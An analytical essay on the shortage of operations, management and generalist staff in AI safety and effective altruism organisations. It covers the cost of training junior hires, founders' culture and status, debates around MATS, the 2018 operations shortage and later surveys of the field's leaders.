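Suppose a successful junior hire brings benefits worth $300,000 over the next few years, after subtracting salary and training costs. The employer gets a third of this before the person moves on, and other organisations in the field get the rest. A failed hire costs the employer *L*, which covers wasted salary, senior staff's time and damage to projects. If the chance of success is *p*, the expected gain is 300,000*p* − (1 − *p*)*L* for the field, but only 100,000*p* − (1 − *p*)*L* for the employer. These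 figures are invented, and the table assumes *p* is 40%.

| Cost of a failed hire | Expected gain to the field | Expected gain to the employer | Chance of success the employer needs to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $108,000 | $28,000 | 17% |
| $100,000 | $60,000 | −$20,000 | 50% |
| $200,000 | $0 | −$80,000 | 67% |

When failure costs $20,000, the employer should hire the newcomer even without outside help. When it costs $100,000, the field gains from the hire but the employer loses. At that cost, the field breaks even at a 25% chance of success but the employer needs 50%, so the employer will refuse every candidate whose chance falls between the two. When failure costs $200,000, the field loses from the hire too.

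Unlike ordinary firms, many AI safety employers would be pleased to see a former trainee do well at another non-profit. An employer that valued the field's gain as much as its own would make the hire in the middle row. This weakens the hypothesis but probably doesn't refute it, because a director has promised funders particular results and has to apologise to participants if their housing arrangements fail.

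Research trainees may belong in the top row and operations trainees further down. A commenter on Clay's post about research fellowships tentatively suggested that research can hardly do harm unless it spreads dangerous information or wastes a mentor's time, but that poor operations work could be quite bad for an organisation. Clay had also heard that organisations were reluctant to take on inexperienced operations staff.

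This seems broadly right. If a fellow's experiment fails, the mentor has lost some time and the fellow has learned something. But a junior operations worker who forgets to run payroll, mishandles a visa or leaks applicants' personal data harms people who had no say in hiring them. Poor recruitment can do damage for years without anyone noticing, because the good candidates a recruiter rejects go to work elsewhere.

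But the contrast depends on the task. A junior employee can draft the participants' handbook or compare venues, and a manager can correct the mistakes before they cause harm. Research can also go badly wrong, if a company relies on a flawed safety test. The harm that failure can cause therefore explains why employers won't let a beginner run a whole event or hiring round. It explains much less well why they offer so few junior jobs under close supervision, unless nobody has time to supervise.

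### When somebody else pays

Research fellowships avoid this problem because a third party, usually a philanthropic funder, pays for the trial. The fellow gets a stipend and some hours of a mentor's time each week, without any employer having to put the fellow on its payroll. Employers then choose among the graduates by their papers and references, without having paid for the ones who disappointed. Pallais similarly used research money to pay for trials of typists.

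In the middle row of the table, the employer would hire if given a grant of a little over $20,000. The field would still gain $60,000, since the grant only shifts part of the cost to the funder. But a grant that covers only the trainee's salary may not be enough for operations, where much of the cost is supervision and damage. The host organisation would also need funding for a manager's time, and a manager with time available.

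The trainee would also need real work in which mistakes could do only limited harm. They might run a twenty-person workshop before a conference for several hundred, or process payments that a second person approves. The same commenter proposed a fellowship with one central hiring round that would place people at different organisations for entry-level operations tasks. Hosts would not have to sort through hundreds of applications, and a trainee who worked at two organisations would leave with two independent references. The Generator Residency instead has residents run their own projects, which protects host organisations, but employers learn less about how a resident would handle somebody else's deadlines.

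Later employers would need a more informative record than a certificate of attendance. Based on Pallais's detailed evaluations, it might cover what the trainee was responsible for, whether they met deadlines, and how much correction their work needed. Supervisors may be too kind to write this honestly, and a trainee with one bad report could struggle to get a second chance in such a small field.

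Making good trainees easier to spot also makes them easier to poach. Vohra (2025), in *Unraveling and Inefficient Matching*, models a market where firms can hire away one another's staff. When rivals struggle to judge those staff, firms hire too early and on too little information, partly to stop rivals from learning about a worker. The early hiring stops when rivals can judge staff very well, but workers still end up in the wrong firms because of lower-tier firms' incentives. For AI safety, this suggests paying hosts for each trainee they supervise rather than expecting them to recover the cost by keeping the good ones.

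### Whether small organisations are right to refuse

Many directors would say that none of this is a market failure. In an organisation of five people, one bad hire is a fifth of the staff. It may take months to recognise the mistake and more to correct it, and meanwhile the other four do less of their own work. Few people would advise such an organisation to risk its survival to benefit the field.

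Advocates of more training can accept all of that, because the hypothesis already assumes that each employer refuses for good reasons. They recommend that someone who can absorb failures should carry the risk. At the odds in the table, a funder that pays for fifty trials can expect about twenty successes, while a five-person organisation that makes one hire has a 60% chance of failure and no other trials to offset it.

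That reply fails if operations trainees belong in the bottom row, where the field gains nothing from the average trial, however large the funder. The only useful remedies would then be to give beginners safer tasks or to choose them better. The dispute partly depends on how much AI safety organisations have lost through failed junior hires. Only employers could supply that figure, and nobody seems to have published an estimate.

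Refusing beginners also has drawbacks, because the post may stay empty or a researcher may do the work badly and resentfully. The football study suggests that the experienced candidate can also be the worse choice, but we can't tell from it how often that is true of people who run fellowships.

### What the hypothesis predicts

If nobody will pay to test newcomers, we would expect larger and better-funded organisations to take on more beginners than small ones doing similar work, because they can survive a mistake. Organisations that do train people should lose many of their best trainees to other employers. And when a funder pays for the salary and supervision, employers who used to refuse beginners should start accepting them. If they still refused, the cost of the trial couldn't be the main obstacle.

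The hypothesis and the network explanation also predict that employers will turn away different people. If contacts decide who gets hired, a well-connected person who has never run anything should do better than a stranger with ten years of successful programme management. The reverse should hold if employers mainly fear untested people, because another employer has already tested the stranger. The comparison would be less clear if employers thought that success elsewhere revealed little about how someone would do in AI safety, because the stranger would then count as untested too.

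A training programme with too many good applicants could run an experiment like Pallais's. It could set a minimum standard, choose by lottery among everyone who met it, and compare the winners' and losers' jobs a year or two later. If employers are overlooking able newcomers, the winners should be more likely than the losers to have generalist jobs, and their employers should be satisfied with them. A clear report on each trainee's work should help the strong trainees most. The programme would also have to check whether its graduates had filled posts that would otherwise have stayed empty, or posts that someone else would have filled.

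## Theory of how a field's early culture shapes later hiring

According to the cultural explanation of the shortage, AI safety organisations picked up their attitudes about which work takes talent when the field was a few dozen people who mostly wrote papers and forum posts, and kept those attitudes after the work had changed. An employer with many contacts and a grant to cover a beginner's first year could still turn down an able administrator because nobody on the hiring panel thinks administration takes talent.

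### Why organisations keep old habits

In *Social Structure and Organizations* (1965), the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe argued that organisations keep features of the period in which they were founded. He used American census data to show that industries formed before the factory age still relied on unpaid family members, while later industries employed more clerks and professionals. Later writers called this persistence imprinting, after the way goslings follow the first moving thing they see.

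Stinchcombe gave three reasons why an old way of organising might survive. It may still be the best way to do the work, people may have built careers and beliefs around it, or the organisation may face so little competition that it can survive without being better than the alternatives. If AI safety employers favour researchers because researchers do these jobs best, the preference is justified, however old it is. A critic has to show that vested interests or weak competition sustain it. Weak competition is plausible, because a badly run non-profit has no customers to lose, and its funders may read its papers without seeing whom it employs.

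In *The People Make the Place* (1987), the organisational psychologist Benjamin Schneider described how such habits could last without anyone defending them. People apply to organisations full of people like themselves, employers choose applicants who fit, and recruits leave if they turn out not to fit. Schneider thought this similarity helps people cooperate at first but later makes them slow to notice that circumstances have changed. In 1998 he and three colleagues compared the personality types of about 13,000 managers in 142 American organisations. Managers in the same organisation resembled one another more than chance would explain, though it's unclear whether attraction, selection or departure was responsible.

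The effects of these steps multiply, so each can be small enough to miss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that equally many insiders and outsiders could do a job well, but that outsiders are half as likely to apply, half as likely to get an offer if they do, and stay half as long. There would then be one outsider for every eight insiders, so outsiders would make up 11% of the staff. Making the hiring panel perfectly fair would raise this only to 20%, because outsiders would still apply less often and leave sooner.

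### Founders' plans and later administrators

The best-known evidence for imprinting inside companies comes from the Stanford Project on Emerging Companies. In the mid-1990s, James Baron, Michael Hannan and Diane Burton began studying nearly 200 young technology firms in Silicon Valley. They asked founders how they had pictured the firm at the start, and classified the answers by how the founders meant to keep employees (through money, interesting work or a sense of belonging), how they meant to coordinate the work, and whether they recruited for specific skills, long-term potential or fit with the team.

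Some combinations came up often. Founders with a "star" model recruited for potential and gave people challenging work and a lot of autonomy. Those with a "commitment" model recruited for fit and relied on loyalty and peer pressure. Those with a "bureaucracy" model relied on defined roles and formal procedures.

*Building the Iron Cage* (Baron, Hannan and Burton, 1999) found that founders' early ideas still influenced staffing years later, even in an industry where badly organised firms soon fail. Firms whose founders had a bureaucratic model went on to employ more managers and administrators relative to other staff, while those whose founders had a commitment model employed fewer. The project also found that firms which changed their model lost more staff and were more likely to fail, so keeping an old culture can make sense even if nobody would choose it today.

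The founders described their original plans from memory, and the models were not randomly assigned. A founder who expected to sell to governments, for example, might have chosen a bureaucratic model and needed more administrators for the same reason.

AI safety non-profits look like a mixture of the star and commitment models, since they recruit for both potential and mission alignment. If the Stanford pattern carries over, they should employ few administrators. That wouldn't necessarily mean they have a shortage, because a founder who never wanted an operations department won't advertise jobs in one. The cultural account can explain jobs that employers advertise and can't fill only if it also assumes that able generalists stay away from a field that doesn't value them, or that employers who have rarely hired generalists are bad at recognising good ones.

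### Kidd's account of the early years

Ryan Kidd, the co-executive director of MATS, gave the fullest version of the cultural explanation in *AI safety undervalues founders* (November 2025). He argues that people in AI safety give researchers and prolific writers more status than founders and fieldbuilders, and that this drives away people who might have built organisations. Kidd declared a conflict of interest, since he is a founder and fieldbuilder himself. He wrote the essay with ChatGPT and called it a set of hot takes with less support than he would like.

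Kidd says that most founders of effective altruism and rationalism, a neighbouring movement devoted to clear reasoning, were academics or individual contributors at technology companies (people who do technical work without managing anyone). He says they admired rigour and the lone genius. Rationalists call this kind of ability, such as doing original research, "wizard power", as opposed to "king power", the ability to raise money and direct other people's efforts.

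He also blames publicity. He says the AI safety founders interviewed on the 80,000 Hours podcast nearly always have research-heavy roles, while the organisations that train people get little attention. Kidd gives no count of episodes, though the claim could be checked with one. Publicity might result from status rather than create it, since podcast hosts have reason to invite guests their listeners already admire.

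The last cause Kidd gives is caution about growth. He says grantmakers sometimes deliberately held back young organisations, and that an influential 2022 memo argued against mass movement building because it would dilute the field's quality. Training programmes and incubators then arrived later than the field needed them.

Most of today's non-profits are younger than the field's early culture, so if the theory is right, their founders must have brought that culture with them. MATS seems to fit. Kidd told the podcast Into AI Safety that he was one of five participants in the MATS pilot, who all came from the first AI safety course that effective altruists in Cambridge ran. He ran a university effective altruism group during his physics PhD, and he thinks the PhD helped a lot when grantmakers still knew little about MATS.

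In the same interview, Kidd said that founders, unlike researchers, have no standard way to win funders' confidence. Top researchers are often the field's top strategic advisers. An aspiring programme director may therefore need a recommendation from someone who has never run a programme and is better at judging research than management.

Outside scholars have described a similar culture. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) argues that the community holds together by building itself up and producing knowledge at the same time. It examines four of the community's activities, which are web forums and career advice, forecasting, research, and prize competitions. A newcomer can earn a reputation in most of these by writing something clever, but none offers a way to earn one through good administrative work, such as running a payroll. The study wasn't designed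 to measure status or hiring, so it is consistent with Kidd's account but doesn't test it.

Kidd's phrase "academic roots" may be misleading. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem and left behind academia's drawbacks, perhaps along with some of its strengths. *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made*, which draws on interviews with people in the field, also lists too little contact with academia among the movement's faults. Universities employ many administrators, so if early AI safety took its respect for research from academia, it did not also adopt the large staff that supports research there.

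Another explanation doesn't depend on history. Kidd suggests that the sceptical, risk-averse temperament that leads people to worry about AI catastrophe rarely leads them to start companies. If he is right, each new cohort would be short of founders even if the early culture had vanished. One commenter thought caution suits the job, because investors in an ordinary start-up can lose only what they put in, while a misguided AI safety organisation could do unlimited harm. Kidd replied that few such start-ups could do that much damage.

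### Whether leadership has low status

Several people have rejected the claim that people in AI safety look down on leaders. The experienced manager who disagreed with Clay about research fellowships thought that leadership and strategy roles probably had the highest status in the field, with government and policy expertise not far behind. Neel Nanda, a researcher and MATS mentor, wrote in reply to Kidd that founding an organisation already brings fairly high status, at least once it seems to have momentum. Another commenter pointed out that the obvious examples of AI safety founders, those of OpenAI, Anthropic and arguably DeepMind, have plenty of recognition.

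But the same experienced manager conceded that management and communications have less status than they deserve, mostly because people with a technology background underestimate them. The head of Redwood Research, a technical safety organisation, told Kidd that MATS struggles to hire partly because working there is less prestigious. He added that status pressures probably made his decisions worse, and that he was keener on novel intellectual work than was ideal for Redwood. His testimony carries some weight because he benefits from the status hierarchy he criticised.

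These views are consistent if people in the field admire those who decide what work to do but not those who make sure it gets done. Kidd lists eight successful founders with research-heavy roles, including Redwood's Buck Shlegeris and METR's Beth Barnes, and they belong to the admired group. Kidd's essay is therefore more persuasive about programme managers and operations staff than about the founders in its title.

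A fieldbuilder who commented on *AI safety undervalues founders* described how low status might lead to a shortage of builders. The commenter knew quite a few very competent builders who had tried AI safety or effective altruism and left, partly because of how people there treated anyone in "operations". When the commenter raised this, people usually replied that the truly committed would do whatever needed doing. Yet the same communities welcome researchers who may have chosen research because they find it interesting or prestigious, so they expect builders to accept low status for the cause without asking researchers for a similar sacrifice.

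If this is common, it would help explain why so few applicants for generalist jobs count as aligned enough. *Parallelizing AI alignment research* (2023), a memo by Kidd, contains some sign of it. Kidd wrote that research contributors and engineers needn't be as value-aligned as research leads, so employers can choose from a larger pool. Few employers seem to make the same allowance for events managers.

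An employer could defend the difference. An engineer usually works on a task that a research lead has defined and will check, while a programme manager decides whom to admit, often without supervision. That is a good reason to ask more of the programme manager, but not of someone who books flights. Some critics hold researchers to the same standard. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, said in the same discussion that he felt very pessimistic about recruiting people who don't care deeply about existential risk, even as researchers.

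Economists would expect an employer to make up for a job's low status with higher pay. AI safety organisations seem to do the reverse, since the median technical job pays more than the median fieldbuilding job. This might mean that employers undervalue fieldbuilders, but richer companies also compete to hire technical staff, which would produce the same gap without any prejudice.

### Whether managers should be researchers

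The strongest defence of current hiring practice is that leadership is easier to teach on the job than mathematics. The former civil servant who joined the debate over Clay's two applicants thought technical people can learn leadership at work if employers give them steadily larger responsibilities and honest feedback. Teaching a manager the mathematics could take years of full-time study in a subject they might hate, and no employer can offer that.

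The head of Redwood argued that the chief executive of an AI safety organisation should spend a lot of time on research, just as Elon Musk should know about rockets, because research is often the organisation's main product and talented researchers are one of its main inputs. Habryka extended the argument to fieldbuilding. He thought the biggest problem at MATS was that almost nobody on its staff was a great researcher or even attempted the kind of work they were trying to cultivate, which made it harder for them to steer the programme. He argued that a non-profit's leaders need their own understanding of the field's central problems because market forces don't correct its mistakes.

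Kidd agreed that strong researchers should lead research organisations. He disagreed about fieldbuilding, advocacy and product companies, and thought their founders might learn on the job. Someone replied that advocates have to understand what to advocate, and that people who don't understand the field shouldn't be building it.

People in this dispute sometimes use "experienced" to mean different things. Nanda said he struggled to think of a successful AI safety organisation without at least one highly experienced co-founder. When another commenter asked about Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, Kidd named its chief operating officer, who joined shortly after it began. A third person objected that Nanda had meant experience in AI safety, and that the officer's LinkedIn profile listed none. If the objector was right about the profile, Apollo is modest evidence for pairing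 a strong researcher with an outside manager, which Nanda said he was happy with.

The argument about training matters much less for jobs outside technical teams, as it did with Clay's two applicants. It also depends on technical people agreeing to manage. Kidd wrote in his 2023 memo that Redwood had shrunk partly because it couldn't train or hire more research managers. This is one remark by someone outside Redwood, but it suggests that even an organisation full of technical people can run short of managers. That would be surprising if each research job really attracts dozens of qualified applicants, because promoting some of them should be an easy way to fill management posts. Technical people may prefer research, as the head of Redwood does, or management may be harder to teach than the argument implies.

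The fieldbuilder who complained about status suspected that poor management was part of the problem. They thought organisations in effective altruism may say they have to hire other effective altruists when they aren't good enough at managing anyone else. Committed friends of the founder can guess what the founder wants, but a stranger needs clear instructions and regular feedback. If this is correct, employers would be right that outsiders do worse under them, but better managers could get good work out of the same people.

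### Caution about growth

In *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* (May 2023), Kidd called three concerns about rapid growth real and important: that training programmes produced more aspiring researchers than there were jobs, that they helped AI companies by training people who then made AI more powerful, and that they filled the field with naive or overly deferential people. MATS advertised mainly by word of mouth and through AI safety and effective altruism channels, and most of its scholars came from those communities. By November 2025, Kidd said he didn't really understand the worry about dilution. He thought a growing field could protect itself by setting high standards for grants and advanced programmes and moderating its forums more strictly.

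Habryka disagreed. He thought that people who are rejected by such filters stay around, feel that the field owes them something, and learn to imitate what selectors look for, which makes every signal of quality less reliable. He believed elite universities had faced similar pressure to lower their admission standards and inflate their grades. Kidd replied that MATS had felt little pressure from rejected applicants.

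Another defence of slow growth is that a field that grows too fast cannot teach newcomers its culture. A commenter compared rapid growth to Eternal September, the period from 1993 when new users began joining the discussion network Usenet faster than regulars could teach them its customs. The severity of this problem depends on the growth rate. If nobody leaves, a field that grows by 25% in a year has four experienced people for every newcomer, while one that triples has two newcomers for every experienced person. Kidd wanted the field to grow between tenfold and a hundredfold in eight years, which means 33% to 78% a year. At the lower rate, experienced people would still clearly outnumber newcomers, by three to one, but at the higher rate there would be little more than one for each newcomer.

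Kidd and Habryka also disagreed about whether growth had already lowered the quality of MATS scholars. Kidd cited an acceptance rate that fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025, along with rising technical scores and mentor ratings. Habryka thought the typical participant had obviously become worse, and claimed that half of the participants couldn't explain why AI might threaten human survival. He added that the acceptance rate would also fall if more people were trying to game the selection. Someone who had attended both an early and a recent cohort guessed that quality had slipped slightly, but remembered more very incompetent people in the early cohort and thought most recent participants were very concerned about the risk.

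Kidd and Habryka partly meant different things by quality. Kidd said that most MATS mentors now want people who can carry out machine-learning research, while Habryka wants people who understand the strategic problem. It is hard to hire good programme managers when the people who run the field disagree about what makes a good participant.

The worry about harm also has some basis. Another commenter spent much of 2018 to 2020 helping the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations, recruit at workshops. The person whose career the commenter had most clearly changed left a job outside machine learning a few months later to work on making AI more capable at OpenAI. The commenter still guessed that the workshops had done more good than harm.

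Caution about growth may have perpetuated the shortage of managers that prompted it. Kidd's 2023 memo recommended that alignment organisations stay small, because an organisation that outgrows its supply of research managers loses its focus. But small organisations offer few jobs in which people can learn to manage, so the supply stays low. To train more managers, organisations would have to accept some badly managed growth for a while, which is what advocates of caution want to avoid.

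Even so, a norm against growth can't by itself explain why training for researchers expanded so much faster than training for everyone else. Someone who feared dilution should have objected to 2,000 research fellows at least as strongly as to 300 other fellows. People in the field would also have to have considered research worth the risk, which brings the argument back to status. The norm has also weakened. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a member of Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team argues for enlarging the field, and the team's job is to increase the number of talented people working to prevent global catastrophes. If caution about growth caused much of the shortage, the shortage should ease after a few years of faster growth.

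### What the cultural explanation predicts

Researchers could test for bias by asking people who hire in the field to rate fictional applications that differ in a single detail. Both applications might list the same management experience and introductory course on AI safety, but one would add a research fellowship and the other an equally selective fellowship in public administration. If employers are following a cultural habit, they should prefer the research fellow even for a job in payroll or events. If they are judging soundly, they should strongly prefer the research fellow for a job setting research priorities but have almost no preference for a bookkeeping job.

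The results for programme managers would be harder to interpret, because a research fellowship also gives people context that may help them do the job. The researchers could ask employers in advance which knowledge the job requires, then give both fictional candidates that knowledge. If employers still preferred the research fellow, prestige would be a more likely explanation.

If this theory is right, organisations whose founders came from outside effective altruism and rationalism should have less trouble finding generalists. They should be compared with insider-founded organisations of similar size, pay and location, since a government institute, for example, also attracts applicants through its famous name and pension scheme. The comparison would also have to track how well the hires do their jobs. If outside founders fill their posts easily but their programme managers then choose poor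 fellows, the insiders' caution would look justified. If both kinds of organisation struggle equally, the cause is probably the job or the pay rather than the culture.

Raising the status of operations roles could also show whether the problem lies with applicants or employers. An organisation could give its head of operations the same pay, title and say over strategy as its head of research, then advertise the post without changing the requirements. If low status had been keeping good people away, more applicants should meet those requirements. If the extra applicants were just as experienced but the panel rejected them for lacking a research background, better pay and titles wouldn't be enough, and the panel would have to explain why the job needed that background.

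## Surveys of leaders and the operations shortage of 2018

Eight years before Kairos and Constellation called generalists the field's biggest talent gap, people in effective altruism were worried about finding operations staff. In March 2018, 80,000 Hours published *Why operations management is one of the biggest bottlenecks in effective altruism* (Todd and Duda, 2018), which argued that operations was among the highest-impact work in the movement and in efforts to reduce existential risk. Within a year, strong applicants were complaining that they could not get hired.

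If such a shortage corrects itself, the years after 2018 should show some sign of it.

### The evidence in 2018

80,000 Hours later edited the article into a career guide, *Operations management*, which draws on a 2017 survey of leaders and advice from 12 people who had worked in operations. Eight of the 12 had worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) or similar organisations concerned with existential risk. So the warning of a shortage came partly from AI safety's early employers, although the survey covered effective altruism as a whole.

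In the survey, leaders named the skills that their own organisation and the wider movement needed most. The table shows how often they named some of these skills.

| Skill | Own organisation | Effective altruism as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| Generalist researchers | 20 | 13 |
| Management | 15 | 18 |
| Operations | 10 | 13 |
| Administrators, assistants and office managers | 10 | 6 |
| Machine learning and AI expertise | 9 | 14 |
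| Movement building and public speaking | 8 | 14 |
| Government and policy expertise | 6 | 23 |
| Other communications | 5 | 3 |

For their own organisations, leaders named generalist researchers twice as often as operations. In 2017, "generalist" often meant a researcher with wide interests, so old surveys are easy to misread. Operations work ranks first only if we combine management, operations and administration, which gives 35 mentions, though some leaders probably named more than one of the three. The survey supports the claim that many leaders wanted staff for this work, but not that they wanted them more than any other kind of staff.

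It also asked what recent hires were worth. The median answer, measured in donations over three years, was $250,000 for a junior hire and $1 million for a senior one. These figures covered every kind of job, so 80,000 Hours asked two managers of operations staff for estimates. One put a good junior operations hire at $300,000 and a senior one at $5 million, and the other gave similarly high figures for excellent staff. These estimates may be too high, because managers tend to think well of people they chose. Valuable employees also aren't necessarily hard to find. A hospital, for example, can't do without cleaners but may have no trouble hiring them.

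80,000 Hours suggested several causes that people still give today: operations staff got little recognition, the movement attracted philosophers and software engineers, and organisations that grew from five people to thirty suddenly needed systems. It recommended higher pay. It also said that, except for work like law and accounting, hiring outsiders usually failed, partly because people less interested in effective altruism were more likely to leave. Some of its interviewees thought this interest mattered less.

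The guide's examples show that some early organisations were willing to promote operations staff to senior roles. Tara Mac Aulay joined the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs the movement's main conferences, as head of operations and became its chief executive. Carrick Flynn, whose first job at FHI was a three-week contract to manage the office, became assistant director of the Centre for the Governance of AI. But the guide encourages people to enter operations, so it will naturally pick success stories, and Flynn admitted that his strong CV made his case unusual.

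### Attempts to fix it

Publicity came first, with 80,000 Hours interviewing Mac Aulay in its podcast episode *How the audacity to fix things without asking permission* and Tanya Singh of FHI about whether operations staff needed to share the movement's values. CEA held an event for people interested in operations. 80,000 Hours also began headhunting, giving employers lists of promising candidates. It stopped in January 2021 because early data suggested that career advice was a better use of its money and the team was running too many programmes (80,000 Hours, 2025). It has since restarted the service.

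Applicants seem to have responded quickly. Six months after the article, the Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA update, September 2018* (2018) praised the "excellent calibre" of applicants for several kinds of job, including operations. This praise is weak evidence on its own, because employers rarely tell their supporters that applicants were poor, but CEA was also close to making offers.

EA Norway, a national effective altruism group, planned a camp to help employers find operations staff and won a grant for it in March 2019, but then dropped the plan. In *An update on Operations Camp 2019*, Chung, Evjen and Ljønes (2019) describe interviewing nine people, listing twelve challenges, and asking 18 operations staff at 11 organisations which were most pressing. Documenting routines and keeping good staff ranked highest, and hiring was not in the top five.

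Chung and colleagues still thought hiring nearly as important as before, but found other problems more urgent. Their list may have understated its importance, because people worried about recruitment could have split their votes between two entries, one for hiring and developing junior staff and another for using outside networks to recruit. The voters also already worked in operations, so they would notice missing documentation every day, while an empty post might worry the director more. When 16 operations staff met in London that October, Evjen and Ljønes found that hiring was among the group's main priorities for the next six to twelve months.

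Poor retention may also cause a hiring problem. An organisation that loses its operations manager every two years must keep hiring replacements, and each one starts without any knowledge the last one did not write down.

### The rejected applicants of 2019

In February 2019, a pseudonymous applicant published *After one year of applying for EA jobs*. The author had ranked 16th among about 6,000 German medical students and had published eight papers. They applied for 20 positions in a year, spent seven or eight weeks of full-time work on the applications, and received no offers. At least six of the rejections were for operations or project management jobs, and the author reached the last stage for four of those six.

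80,000 Hours had told readers that a background in operations was useful but not necessary, because someone smart and hardworking with the right mindset could learn quickly. This applicant seemed to fit that description. We don't know whom the employers hired, so they may have found better people, and the author thought that experience outside research and hospitals might have helped. But the applicant reached the last stage four times, and so was presumably a serious contender.

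Another applicant replied that they had had more success in 2018. After spending at least 100 hours on applications, they received offers from a summer research fellowship, an AI safety research camp and FHI's Research Scholars Programme, all of which let newcomers try research. This is only one case, but it shows that research already had such programmes when operations applicants were mostly competing for ordinary jobs.

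In the 2019 EA Survey of people involved in effective altruism, 29% said a lack of suitable job opportunities was a significant barrier to greater involvement, and 23% said it was too hard to get a job in the movement.

*EA is vetting-constrained* (March 2019) blamed a lack of capacity to assess new projects. It argued that the movement had money and able people, but that the money kept going to established organisations that no longer needed much more. If funders assessed and funded more new organisations, it said, the able people would eventually find jobs in them. One reply, from a funder's point of view, said that besides assessment, new teams needed advice and sometimes a different plan. Experienced grantmakers and mentors were scarce too.

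Acting on that argument could worsen the operations shortage before easing it, because every new organisation needs people to run payroll and manage staff. Funding twenty new teams would create jobs for applicants whom other employers had rejected, but only if the founders were willing to hire them.

### Why employers and applicants could both be right

Suppose ten organisations each want one operations manager, and the same 100 people apply to all of them. If employers think only six of the applicants are good enough, four posts stay empty and 94 people are rejected. The employers will then report a shortage of operations managers while the applicants report a surplus.

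The 2018 campaign probably widened this gap, because an article can reach thousands of readers in a week, while an organisation may take months to create one new post. Employers and applicants also had different jobs in mind. In a discussion around January 2022, someone who had worked in operations at an AI research centre rated the need for various roles from 0 to 10. Chiefs of staff and personal assistants to leaders scored 9, managers 8 and junior project managers 5. A graduate who reads that the movement desperately needs "operations people" will probably apply for the junior jobs, where the need was rated lowest.

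Receiving too many applications may also push employers back towards hiring through personal contacts. *Is EA still ‘talent-constrained’?*, a later post, predicts that any job its writer advertised would fill their inbox "by lunch", and says they would try their professional network before running a full hiring round. This is sensible for an employer with little time, but if many employers do it, a campaign that attracts outsiders could reduce those outsiders' chances of being hired.

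### Easing and return

In 2020, 80,000 Hours added a note to its article saying that the need had become somewhat less severe. More people wanted operations jobs, several hiring rounds had succeeded, and hiring people who weren't already active in effective altruism seemed easier than before. There were fewer openings and more competition for them. 80,000 Hours partly credited its own article for the change, so its assessment isn't neutral. Someone at the organisation more modestly described the situation as a bit easier than before but still difficult.

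The relief lasted about two years. In the 2022 discussion, someone who worked on hiring at Open Philanthropy could easily name more than ten organisations or projects struggling to find skilled and aligned operations staff. They thought the problem had grown over the previous year as mature organisations expanded and new ones started. 80,000 Hours agreed that it had probably worsened, and now says in its guide that funding growth in 2021 and 2022 increased the need for operations staff.

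Another person, who had hired operations staff for two remote organisations, had never noticed a shortage. They remembered two or three highly skilled candidates per round in 2018 and about ten by 2022, though the rounds were at different organisations. One of the two could also recruit from people interested in a wide range of causes. They suspected that the organisations struggling to hire were those that offered low pay and status and required staff to live in San Francisco, London or Oxford. If they are right, some of the shortage arose because few people will move to an expensive city for a modest salary.

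CEA still received an average of 54 applications for each person it hired across seven of its core jobs, according to its figures from 2022. Not all of those jobs were in operations.

### What leaders said in later surveys

People who run effective altruism organisations have met every year since 2016, according to the EA Forum's *Leaders Forum* entry. The organisers renamed the event the Coordination Forum in 2020 and the Meta Coordination Forum in 2022. They have surveyed attendees, and 80,000 Hours and others have published some of the results.

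These surveys are better evidence about mood than about particular jobs. In 2019, organisations rated their shortage of talent at 3 out of 5 and their shortage of money at 1. According to *michel's quick takes*, the 2023 survey covered talent pipelines, fieldbuilding projects and mistakes in community building. Ordinary members could also answer some of the same questions, but only 36 did, and Michel warned that they were probably not representative.

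The survey of 25 leaders that Clay cited in the argument about research fellowships is almost certainly Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey*, published in January 2025. Leaders rated skills from 1 to 7 by which would be "most valuable to recruit for across the EA movement" over the next five years. Leadership and strategy averaged highest, at 6.8, while philosophical training averaged only 3.0. Management, media experience, and government and policy expertise also scored well, and many technical skills scored lower. Leaders disagreed less about operations than about most other skills.

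Clay wrote that the seven most valued skills all concerned management or communications. An experienced manager replied that leadership and policy expertise belong to neither category, and that policy already has a substantial talent pipeline. Clay's broader point still holds, since most of the top skills were not technical research skills.

But the leaders' answers about skills applied to the whole movement, not just to AI safety. They thought that AI should receive 26.8% of the movement's resources, with most of the rest going to global health, animal welfare and other causes. The organisers had also chosen people with the movement's public image and funding in mind. They invited some because they worked in communications or fundraising, so it's unsurprising that the group valued media skills.

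The change in wording also makes it hard to say whether the shortage has grown. Respondents to the 2017 survey reported what their organisations needed, while those in 2024 rated what would be valuable to recruit over five years. A leader with an excellent operations manager and no vacancy could still have given operations a 7 in 2024.

Turning down a capable finalist may be a close decision for many employers, which may explain why they leave posts empty after interviewing good candidates. In the 2024 survey, the median leader valued a second-choice junior hire at $95,000, and Rethink Priorities thought this might barely cover the cost of hiring one. The averages, though, suggest that the runner-up would usually be well worth hiring. On average, leaders would have wanted about $89,000 to accept their second choice for a junior job instead of their first, and about $272,000 to leave the job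 unfilled.

These estimates deserve considerable caution. Leaders had 30 minutes for the whole survey, and some later said they had felt rushed and unprepared. A member of the survey team suspected that, if the high valuations were misleading, it was more likely because leaders wanted to give socially acceptable answers than because they were confused.

The leaders sounded more welcoming to outsiders than the field's past hiring practices would suggest. Of the statements about AI safety, they agreed most strongly that the work should include many more people who aren't into effective altruism. Rethink Priorities also asked seven respondents from other organisations how much experience of effective altruism they wanted in their staff, and most said that basic knowledge was enough, even for senior jobs. Seven answers are too few to generalise from. Knowing about effective altruism is also different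 from having context in AI safety, and leaders who favour newcomers in a survey may not be willing to spend six months training one.

Leaders can report what they wish they had, but they can't see the able administrators who never applied. Their ratings also can't show whether a shortage comes from low pay, a narrow network or a sensible refusal to lower standards. It would be more useful to ask each organisation how many posts it advertised last year, how long each stayed open, and why it turned down the last few candidates. In April 2026, someone gathered recent published material on hiring in AI safety and still found only anecdotes about whether the field lacked leaders and founders.

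### How people got in

Coefficient Giving's survey is more useful for learning how people entered the field than whom employers need. Asya, who works on the funder's capacity-building team, says the funder ran the survey in 2020 and again in 2023, when 329 people responded. Respondents included staff of AI companies and safety organisations, as well as promising people early in their careers. They listed, without prompting, the four most important influences on their career path.

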